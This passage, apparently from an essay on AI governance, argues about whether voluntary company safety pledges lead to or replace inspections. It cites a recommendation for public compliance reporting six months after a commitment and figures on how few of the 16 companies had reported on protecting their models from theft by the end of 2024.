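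But refusing the pledge would not have produced inspections. Inspectors need a rule to check, and a government that has accepted the rule has one fewer argument against inspections. Whether the pledge leads to inspections or replaces them seems to depend largely on how specific it is and whether anyone has to report on compliance. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, six months after making a commitment, on what they did about each part of it. The White House set no such deadline in 2023. By the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing showing that they were keeping their promises to protect their models from theft.
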